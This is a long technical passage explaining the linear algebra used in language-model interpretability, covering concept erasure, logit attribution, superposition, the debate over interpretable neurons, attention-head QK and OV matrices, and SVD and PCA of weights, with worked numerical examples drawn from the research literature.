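The methods in the last two columns both erase the concept, but LEACE changes the activations only a fifth as much. It makes the smallest change, on this measure, of any method that equalises the averages with a matrix and a constant shift. The two columns would agree if δ were an eigenvector of Σ, for instance if the entries varied independently and by equal amounts, which is rare in real activations.

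The guarantee covers only linear probes, and a model's later layers are nonlinear. Methods that retrain a model to forget dangerous facts have a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity facts, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Tracing a prediction to its sources

A token's logit is the score a model gives it before the final softmax. Wang and colleagues split logits into one dot product per attention head to explain why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John". Researchers call this direct logit attribution and usually apply it to the difference between two logits, because adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the probabilities.

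Suppose the row for "Mary" in the final matrix is (1, 1) and the row for "John" is (1, −1). Subtracting John's row from Mary's gives (0, 2). The dot product of (0, 2) with (2, 1) is 2, so a head that writes (2, 1) favours "Mary" by 2. The dot product with (1, −3) is −6, so a head that writes (1, −3) favours "John" by 6. Taking the dot product of every component's output with this one direction ranks the components by how much they contribute to the choice.

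The method also works on single neurons. An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation, a single number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Its direct contribution to a token's logit is therefore its activation times the dot product of w with the token's row, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. A negative activation can also promote a token, because it adds a multiple of −w. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in this way, both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron didn't include "John".

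Direct logit attribution leaves out indirect effects. A vector written in layer 3 may matter mainly because layer 9 reads it and writes something else, and the first vector's dot product with a token's row doesn't measure that effect. Researchers have built many tools, known as lenses, to translate intermediate activations into words. In *the logit lens zoo* (2026), a guide to these tools, mischief loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into output people can more or less interpret, usually a probability for each token. The original logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream partway through, skipping the remaining layers.

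The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the remaining layers into account. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change that gives the best linear approximation to how a small change in one vector alters another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) used the lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may not have written. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions, and some positions add a lot of noise. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how to weight them, mostly by discarding clusters that give poor results. The finished lens is still a single matrix at each layer, and using it takes one matrix multiplication. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read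 the vectors that neurons write.

### What a change of basis preserves

The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) form an orthonormal basis of the plane, so a vector's coordinates in this basis are its dot products with the two basis vectors. The vector (3, 1) has coordinates 2.6 and −1.8, and the vector (1, −3), which is perpendicular to it, has coordinates −1.8 and −2.6. The dot product of these two coordinate pairs is −4.68 + 4.68 = 0, so the vectors are still perpendicular in the new coordinates, and both still have length √10.

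A shear doesn't preserve dot products or lengths. The shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) turns (3, 1) into (4, 1) and (1, −3) into (−2, −3). Their dot product changes from 0 to −11, and their lengths are no longer equal.

A linear probe gives the same output after the shear if its direction changes to compensate. The original direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.2), and (0.6, 0.2) · (4, 1) = 2.6, as before. A change of coordinates therefore doesn't affect whether a probe can detect a concept, but it can affect whether two concepts are perpendicular. Calling them perpendicular requires a reason to trust the model's own lengths and angles. Layer normalisation is a partial reason, because it divides by a length and would give different results on sheared vectors.

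### An algorithm that appears in the Fourier basis

Researchers often change basis because a pattern that fills a whole table in one basis takes up only a few entries in another. The standard example is Nanda's modular addition network, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network's embedding table has one row for each number from 0 to 112, so each column is a list of 113 values. Nanda rewrote these columns in the Fourier basis, which consists of one constant vector plus a cosine wave and a sine wave for each of 56 frequencies, making 113 vectors in all. These vectors are mutually perpendicular, and dividing each by its length makes the basis orthonormal.

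For lists of four values, the same calculation uses the basis vectors (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2, (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. The list (5, 3, 1, 3) has dot products of 6, 2.83, 0 and 0 with them. Two numbers now describe the list instead of four, one for a constant and one for a cosine wave. The squared length is 44 in both the original basis and the new one.

Only a few frequencies had large coefficients in the trained network, which suggested what algorithm it used. For one frequency k, let θ be k × 360°/113. The network represents a number a by cos(aθ) and sin(aθ), a point on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding their angles, as on a clock. The identity cos((a + b)θ) = cos(aθ)cos(bθ) − sin(aθ)sin(bθ) and a similar one for the sine reduce this to multiplication and addition. Each possible answer c then gets a score of cos((a + b − c)θ), which is highest when c is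 the correct remainder. With k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and a neighbouring wrong answer 0.998. Summing the scores over several frequencies separates them clearly.

Nanda tested this explanation by removing everything the algorithm didn't need, and the network's performance sometimes improved. The work used no probes or steering vectors. The basis change applied to lists of values across the possible inputs, so someone looking at activations only one input at a time might not have thought of it.

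Each frequency needs two numbers, a cosine and a sine, so it occupies a plane and no single direction can represent it. Hewitt cites a similar case in language models, where Engels and colleagues (2025) found the days of the week arranged in a ring. In Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah argued in 2024 that features with several dimensions are not a serious problem, because most existing methods could adapt to them with little change. By contrast, he argued, a failure of linearity would force researchers to start over.

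### Axes that matter and directions that don't fit

In some parts of a model, the choice of coordinate axes affects what the network computes. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In the orthonormal basis along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same vector has coordinates 0 and 1.41. ReLU would leave both unchanged, so the result would still be (1, −1) in the original basis. Researchers therefore say that an MLP's hidden layer, where each axis is one neuron, has a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such entry-by-entry step between layers. Apart from layer normalisation, the operations on it are all matrix multiplications and additions, so rotating the whole stream would not change the predictions if the matrices were rotated to match.

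Neurons are the obvious place to look for concepts, but in early work many neurons responded to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

For example, a network could represent three concepts in two dimensions using directions 120° apart, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, which leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network detects the right concepts but at half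 strength. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

The three vectors f₁, f₂ and f₃ can't be a basis of the plane, because a basis of the plane has exactly two vectors. Coordinates are no longer unique, since (1, 0) equals both f₁ and −f₂ − f₃. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has many more items, each with its own direction, than the activation x has entries. Of the possible ways to write x, the autoencoder selects one that keeps few items active. For each item, it computes max(0, x · e + c), where e is a learned direction and c is an offset. It then rebuilds x by multiplying each item's learned output vector by that result and adding them up.

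nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses this formula to replace the parts of GPT-2. One dictionary describes the queries of the attention heads and another the keys, with roughly 10 to 20 items active for each token. The dot product of a rebuilt query and key, divided by 8, should then match the head's original attention score.

Autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a language model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolation and is now old. Bushnaq has also argued that the features a model computes with needn't form a dictionary for its activations. If the direction for "dog" is the sum of those for "furry" and "loyal", later layers might read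 all three, but a dictionary containing all three would describe the same part of the activation twice.

Even a perfect dictionary would not remove accidental connections from the weights. If one component writes along f₁ and another reads along f₂, their connection has strength f₁ · f₂ = −0.5, even if the two concepts are unrelated. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study such connections in a one-layer transformer. They call a connection interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

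### The return to individual neurons

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. In Cammarata's view, the neurons of modern models are mostly understandable as they are, so researchers can study them without first training a dictionary.

Neurons in current models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata judges each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so improvements in the networks don't explain the whole difference.

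Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model behind some of the original examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. With a different architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars. If networks mixed unrelated concepts because they ran out of room, the smaller versions should have been harder to interpret.

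For language models, the percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and regards the result as one neuron whose role developed over time. Someone who saw only the final list of texts might well call it several unrelated jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that such thresholds affect the percentages and advises against relying too heavily on the figures.

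Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this difficulty by examining what neurons output as well as what activates them. The neuron that promotes "John" responds to password crackers and Gospels, but its output has a single meaning. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. A third objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

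Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that explanations built from MLP neurons could be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A judge model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate in a fairly easy test where the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and simulated its strong activations token by token from the description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage as the best possible repair of this kind. The team concedes that some neurons have unrelated functions.

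Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the finding about removing 92.2% of activations came from one model, and repeated the test on 23 open models, with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for anyone to read as an explanation. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' 100 neurons, because those control one grammatical behaviour, while inneratom-ai's test preserves nearly everything the model can do. The test doesn't measure whether each neuron has one function. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90%.

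testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire's results depend on. Interpretability is most useful for predicting behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so descriptions of neurons should also hold on unusual inputs such as gibberish, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, and attempts to bypass its safety training. This seems the more serious objection for anyone who wants to use neurons for safety. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary web text could still behave differently during an attack.

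The two camps may also be looking at different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and partly because the stream needs compression much more. The arithmetic for GPT-2 small supports the point about the stream. Its 12 MLPs have 36,864 neurons in total, and each writes along its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. At most 768 of those directions can be mutually perpendicular, even if there is no superposition among the neurons.

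## How are matrix products, rank and SVD used?

A model's weights stay fixed after training, unlike its activations, which change with every text. By studying the weights, researchers hope to learn what a component would do on any input, including untested ones. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues set out the basic method of multiplying together matrices that the model applies one after another and studying the product.

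### Two products for each attention head

In GPT-2 small, let Q, K and V be the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values, and let O be the matrix that expands the result to the residual stream's full size. If a head attends to a single position, where the residual stream holds the vector x, the value is Vx and the head writes O(Vx). This equals (OV)x, so one matrix, the OV matrix, describes everything the head copies, apart from some constants. If the head attends to several positions, it writes the attention-weighted average of these results.

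The second product describes which positions the head attends to. Let x be the stream at the current position and y the stream at an earlier one. The attention score, before the division by 8, is the dot product of the query Qx and the key Ky, or (Qx)ᵀ(Ky), where ᵀ marks a transpose. Transposing a product reverses its order, so the score equals xᵀ(QᵀK)y. The matrix in the middle, QᵀK, is the QK matrix, which takes in two vectors and gives one number.

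Two matrices can be multiplied only if the inner numbers of their shapes agree, and the outer numbers give the shape of the result.

| Calculation | Shapes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value, Vx | (64 × 768)(768 × 1) | 64 × 1 |
| Output, O(Vx) | (768 × 64)(64 × 1) | 768 × 1 |
| OV matrix | (768 × 64)(64 × 768) | 768 × 768 |
| QK matrix, QᵀK | (768 × 64)(64 × 768) | 768 × 768 |
| Wrong order, VO | (64 × 768)(768 × 64) | 64 × 64 |

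Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a head's values have one entry. Let V be the row (1, 2) and O the column (3, 1). V maps the stream vector (1, 1) to the value 3, and O maps that value to (9, 3), which the head writes to the stream. The OV matrix, with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), maps (1, 1) directly to (9, 3).

Let Q be the row (1, 0) and K the row (0, 1). If the current position holds (2, 5) and an earlier one holds (4, 3), the query is 2, the key is 3 and the score is their product, 6. Swapping the two vectors changes the score to 20, because the score depends on which vector is used for the query and which for the key.

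Nobody runs a model with the multiplied-out QK and OV matrices, because these large products are much slower to use than the thin matrices they are made from. They are useful because they let a researcher study separately which positions a head attends to, which the QK matrix determines, and what the head copies from those positions, which the OV matrix determines.

### How einsum prevents some mistakes

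The order of these products depends on whether vectors are written as columns or rows. Elhage and colleagues use columns, while Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use rows, which turns OV into VO and QᵀK into QKᵀ. A newcomer who copies a formula from one paper into code that follows the other convention may get a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a 768 × 768 one, and ordinary matrix multiplication will not raise an error, since the shapes fit in both orders.

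With einsum, the programmer gives each axis a letter. The instruction for the OV matrix is `oh,hi->oi`, where o stands for the output entries, h for the head's 64 entries and i for the input entries. The function matches axes that share a letter and sums over any letter missing after the arrow. The instruction for the QK matrix is `hi,hj->ij`, so the programmer doesn't need to write a transpose.

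If the programmer labels O's axes the wrong way round, as `ho`, then h has size 768 in one matrix and 64 in the other, and the code stops with an error. But einsum can't check what the letters mean, so ending the QK instruction with `ji` returns a matrix of the right shape with the two positions' roles swapped. In the toy example, the score would be 20 instead of 6.

### What a rank of 64 rules out

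An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but O and V together have only 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304, a sixth as many. Doubling V and halving O leaves the product unchanged, as does multiplying V by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix R and O by R⁻¹, since (OR⁻¹)(RV) = OV. This makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 of the parameters redundant, and it means that individual entries of a value vector have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about queries and keys.

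In GPT-2 small, a head's OV matrix has rank at most 64, so its determinant is always zero. The low rank limits both what the head can read and what it can write. The toy head shows both limits. It copies nothing from (2, −1), because the value is 2 − 2 = 0, and everything it writes is a multiple of (3, 1). A head in GPT-2 small ignores at least 704 dimensions and writes only within a subspace of at most 64, so it can't change the part of the stream perpendicular to that subspace. The QK matrix also has rank at most 64 but usually involves different subspaces, so a head can attend to a position because of one feature and copy another.

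A head receives a faint version of nearly every concept, unless training has prevented this. On average, a randomly chosen direction has 64/768, or one twelfth, of its squared length inside the 64 dimensions that the head reads. The 12 heads in a layer have 768 dimensions between them, just enough to cover the whole stream.

Products can also connect different layers. If one head writes along (3, 1) and a later head's V is the row (1, −3), their product is 3 − 3 = 0, and the later head copies nothing from the earlier one. If V is instead (1, 0), the product is 3. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights, because the model never stores them.

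### From tokens to tokens

Two more matrices extend the calculation to the vocabulary. Let E be the embedding matrix, with a column for each token, and U the final matrix, with a row for each token. The product UOVE is a table with a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens. Each entry shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. A similar product, EᵀQᵀKE, gives the attention score for each pair of tokens.

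Elhage and colleagues could explain small models with one attention layer and no MLPs almost entirely from these tables. They also used the tables to explain an odd error. A head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". This is because the OV table determines that "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay", whichever word is current, and the QK table only determines how strongly "in" or "at" attends to "keep".

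Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, though, so it needs summarising. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies spectral analysis to the same two products in small models that do the Mary and John task. (Spectral here means based on eigenvalues or singular values.)

### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

Many heads make the token they attend to more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues wanted to detect this copying automatically. An eigenvector of UOVE with a positive eigenvalue is a weighted set of tokens that raises the logits of the same set, as when plural words raise the logits of plural words. The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. If the eigenvalues are 3, 2 and −1, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. A score of 1 means all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive,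 and a random matrix should score near zero, since it tends to have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy significantly, which agreed with what the team found by reading the tables. Negative eigenvalues can be informative too. A head that attends to its own position and writes −x there would delete x from the stream, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that do this.

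The 50,000 × 50,000 matrix UOVE is inconveniently large. Because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, a researcher can move UO to the other end and compute the nonzero eigenvalues from VEUO, which is only 64 × 64. In the toy head, OV has eigenvalues 5 and 0, and VO is the single number 5.

A high score doesn't guarantee copying. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens and the table has rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect score, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

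The eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (2, 3), point in almost the same direction, so writing the first token, (1, 0), in terms of them takes a large amount of each with opposite signs: 3(1, 1) − (2, 3). The matrix keeps the first part and doubles the second, which gives (3, 3) − (4, 6) = (−1, −3). The token's effect on itself is the first entry, −1, even though both eigenvalues are positive. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, that effect would be an average of the eigenvalues weighted by squares, so it couldn't be negative when all the eigenvalues are positive.

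The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues imply that tokens promote themselves on average. Elhage and colleagues treated the score as strong evidence rather than proof, and also examined the diagonal directly.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses eigenvalues to test its account of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared, an induction head at a second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next token. This requires an OV matrix that copies tokens and a QK matrix that matches identical ones. In a two-layer model, both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues for every induction head.

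### SVD step by step

Eigenvectors suit questions about copying because they let researchers compare an input with an output in the same space. Researchers use SVD to find which inputs a matrix responds to and what outputs it produces. The matrix M from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), is an example.

1. Compute MᵀM, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25).
2. Find its eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 45 and 5. Divided by their lengths, these are M's input directions.
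3. Take the square roots of the eigenvalues. These are the singular values, about 6.71 and 2.24.
4. Apply M to each input direction and divide the result by its length. This gives the output directions, about (0.32, 0.95) and (0.95, −0.32).

Software computes the SVD of a matrix M with a single command. Textbooks call the input directions right singular vectors and the output directions left singular vectors. The names "input" and "output" come from *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial that compares each pair of directions to a neuron without an activation function. For each pair, M takes the dot product of a vector with the input direction, multiplies it by the singular value, and outputs a vector of that size along the output direction.

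The tutorial also explains why SVD works. The first input direction is the one that M stretches most, the second is the most stretched of those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The outputs are then perpendicular too. If the first two weren't, tilting the first input slightly towards or away from the second would produce a longer output, which is impossible because the first input was already the most stretched.

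M is the sum of two rank-1 matrices, one from each pair of directions. The first has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The second has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

**Low-rank approximation** keeps the terms with the largest singular values and drops the rest. The squares of M's entries add up to 50, and so do the squares of its singular values, 45 and 5. Keeping only the first term therefore leaves a squared error of 5. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank 1 has a smaller error. For instance, keeping M's second row and replacing the first with zeros leaves a squared error of 9.

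The theorem measures error over the entries of the matrix, which may not be the error a researcher cares about. If a model applied M only to multiples of (1, −1), the "best" approximation would map them all to zero, and the discarded term would have been the only useful one.

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Elhage and colleagues wrote a library that sped up calculations with low-rank matrices by reordering products. Reordering is safe for eigenvalues, but they accidentally did it for the Frobenius norm too, which depends on singular values. In the toy head, the norm of OV is √50, about 7.07, while the norm of VO is 5. The error affected one diagram, which showed how strongly second-layer heads used the output of first-layer heads. The corrected diagram kept the main connection and added others, including one from a head that attends to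 the last several tokens. Someone who had learned eigenvalues and singular values only as similar-looking procedures would be unlikely to spot this error.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is SVD applied to data instead of weights. The researcher puts one activation in each row of a matrix, subtracts the average activation from every row, and computes the SVD. The input directions are the principal components, ordered by how much the data vary along them. Elhage and colleagues applied PCA to embedding tables and final matrices and found that, in models with a wide stream, both used a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which left the rest free to carry information between layers.

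PCA ranks directions by variance, but a concept can lie along a direction with little variance. The four activations in the LEACE example were (3, 2) and (−1, −2), where a concept was present, and (1, 2) and (−3, −2), where it was absent. Their first principal component is about (0.75, 0.66) and accounts for 95% of the variance. Along it, the activations with the concept score 3.6 and −2.1, and those without it score 2.1 and −3.6, so no threshold separates them. The second component, about (0.66, −0.75), accounts for only 5% of the variance. Along it, the activations with the concept score 0.5 and 0.8, and those without it score −0.8 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero separates them. A researcher who kept only the first component would lose this separation.

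### Reading words from weight matrices

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black, of the AI safety company Conjecture, asked whether the SVD of a weight matrix shows what the matrix is for. They worked mostly with GPT-2 medium, a larger, 24-layer version of GPT-2 small. They computed the SVD of an OV matrix or an MLP matrix, took the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream, and multiplied each by the final matrix to get a score for every token. Then they read the highest-scoring tokens. This procedure doesn't require running the model on any text.

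Many of the lists had an obvious theme. One head in a late layer had separate directions for writing, recordings, journals and Twitter. The two ends of a direction could also have different themes, as in another head where one end listed words about fire and the other listed words about ice. Random matrices produced no themes. The first singular vector was usually dull and listed very common or very rare tokens. Davis Brown, who had used SVD on image models, replied that the top direction was also harder to interpret in those models, and in one of them often encoded something like fur.

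To get beyond examples, Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 for each MLP input matrix, in about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. Directions in later layers were interpretable more often, and most in the first few layers made no sense. They then had GPT-3 label directions in three sizes of GPT-2, and it found themes in about 70–80% of them. In the hand labels, directions with smaller singular values were less interpretable, but GPT-3's labels showed no such decline over the first 30 directions. Millidge and Black thought GPT-3 tended to report themes that weren't there, so the decline in the hand labels seems more reliable.

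They also deleted single directions from the weights. Removing the fire direction made the model less likely to say "fire" where the word fit the text, and had more effect than removing other directions from that head. It rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many components do similar work. The method had little success with QK matrices.

Readers raised several objections in the comments.

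The most technical objection concerns singular values that are nearly equal. The matrix with rows (2.01, 0) and (0, 2) has singular vectors along the coordinate axes. Changing its rows to (2, 0.01) and (0.01, 2) alters each entry by at most 0.01, but the singular vectors then point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The subspace they span is stable, but the individual vectors aren't, so interpreting them one by one would be unwise. The original plot made many singular values look almost identical. Millidge and Black replied that the plot was misleading because it included the zeros beyond rank 64, and that the nonzero values were reasonably well spaced.

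Another reader pointed out that SVD also finds sensible themes in a simple table of how often each word occurs in each document. Themes in the weights might therefore reflect ordinary word associations and reveal little about what a head computes. I think this limits what the lists can show, but the deletion experiments partly address the objection, since deleting some directions did affect the words listed for them.

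A third objection is that SVD can return no more directions than the matrix has rank, all of them perpendicular. If a model stores many concepts along directions that are only nearly perpendicular, SVD can't recover them. The superposition example had three directions 120° apart. If a matrix is the sum of three rank-1 terms, each of which reads one of those directions and writes it back unchanged, its rows are (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both singular values are 1.5 and any two perpendicular directions are valid singular vectors, so you can't tell from the SVD that there were three concepts.

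Researchers still use the method. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) applies it to OV matrices in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B to investigate heads that earlier work had linked to recalling facts. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) instead projects the final matrix onto a head's whole subspace. This should avoid the problem with nearly equal singular values, since the subspace is the stable part.

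### Do singular vectors match what a model uses?

A list of related words doesn't show that a model relies on a direction. To test for reliance in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues computed the SVD of every head's QK and OV matrices and of the MLP matrices. They gave each singular direction a multiplier between 0 and 1, then trained the multipliers to keep the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many multipliers as possible to zero.

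On the Mary and John task, the reduced model kept about 9% of the directions and agreed with the original on 77% of examples. Its accuracy was 0.70, against 0.79 for the full model. On the pronoun task, about 3% of the directions gave 86% agreement. On a third task, which requires a number greater than one in the text, 5% of the directions gave only 33% agreement, so the claim that pruning has "minimal impact" doesn't hold for every task.

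The useful directions were often not the ones with the largest singular values. In one head that copies names, the top direction mainly detected the first token of the text. The 7th separated names such as "Mary" from actions such as "went", and the 28th responded to names in general. Keeping the largest singular values worked much worse than keeping the directions that training had selected. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) makes a related case by comparing the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those of random matrices. It looks for learned features wherever they differ, among the smallest singular values as well as the largest.

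Ahmad and colleagues concede that they had no formal justification for assuming that singular directions are the right units. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, provide a partial justification for QK matrices. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions while an attention head learned to attend whenever one feature was present at the current position and another at the earlier one. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along those two features. When they used 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 such pairs, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors.

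By their theorem for a single pair, the singular vector points along (YYᵀ)⁻¹y, where the columns of Y are the features at the earlier position and y is the feature that matters. Suppose there are two features, y = (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then YYᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the formula gives (1, −1). This is 45° away from y, but its dot product with y is 1 and its dot product with the other feature is 0. This direction is better for the head to use because it detects y without interference from the other feature, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know how the model represents y. The two directions are the same when the features are spread evenly in all directions.

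Several pairs can line up at once only if the features are nearly perpendicular. In the toy model, training pushed the features that the head used into that arrangement. Real models have many heads that use overlapping features, so their features may not end up arranged this way. Franco and colleagues therefore derived a prediction they could check in real models, that a few singular directions should account for most of an attention score. They found this in GPT-2 and Pythia. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the SVD of QK matrices to trace how heads interact on a single prompt.

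### Pieces that don't have to be perpendicular

When the SVD's perpendicular directions are a problem, one solution is to use rank-1 terms whose directions don't have to be perpendicular. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split each weight matrix into a sum of such terms, which can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. In the example with three directions 120° apart, such a sum could include all three.

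A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. The method chooses one by training the pieces so that the model needs as few as possible on any one input, and so that removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged. Requiring this for every combination rules out pieces that cancel each other, since removing both would have no effect but removing either alone would change the output. During training, the method searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

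Braun and colleagues applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces were interpretable, and some attention computations were spread over several heads, which an SVD of one head at a time would miss. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons. The method needed fewer active pieces than transcoders for the same accuracy. (A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates a layer instead of an activation.) The model is about half the size of GPT-2 small, so we don't yet know how well the method works on large models.

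### An exact matrix for a single prompt

Weight matrices can be multiplied together only up to the first nonlinear step. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, NeurIPS 2025 workshop) gets past this limit by computing matrices that apply only to one prompt. The method freezes the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and part of each activation function for that prompt, then computes one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the results reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. This worked in Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

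The exact match need not extend to other inputs. For example, x² can be written as x times x, and freezing one factor at 3 gives the linear function 3x. This correctly returns 9 at x = 3, but at x = 4 it returns 12 instead of 16. Even at x = 3, its slope is 3, while the slope of x² is 6. The match is also weak evidence about how the model works, because many other matrices would send the same embeddings to the same final vector, including some of rank 1 that have nothing to do with the model's workings. The case for Golden's matrices therefore depends on whether the frozen parts are sensible ones to freeze, and on what we can learn from the matrices.

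A few directions dominated their SVDs. Golden measures this by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. For M, it is 50/45, or 1.11. Averaged over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the matrix for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the top input directions in Llama corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the top output directions to possible next words such as "most" and "first".

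In a pilot test, Golden computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the middle of a model that was processing a different prompt. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B, continuing a sentence about a trip to Arizona, placed the bridge in the Grand Canyon and said it might be the name of a trail. The paper gives one such example for each of three models and doesn't compare the method with an ordinary steering vector, which would be the obvious next test.

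## What do working researchers report using, and how good is that evidence?

Nobody seems to have surveyed interpretability researchers about the mathematics they use, and two searches found no such survey. Mentors' lists show what experienced people say newcomers should learn, so evidence of actual use has to come from learners' accounts, interviews, software and papers.

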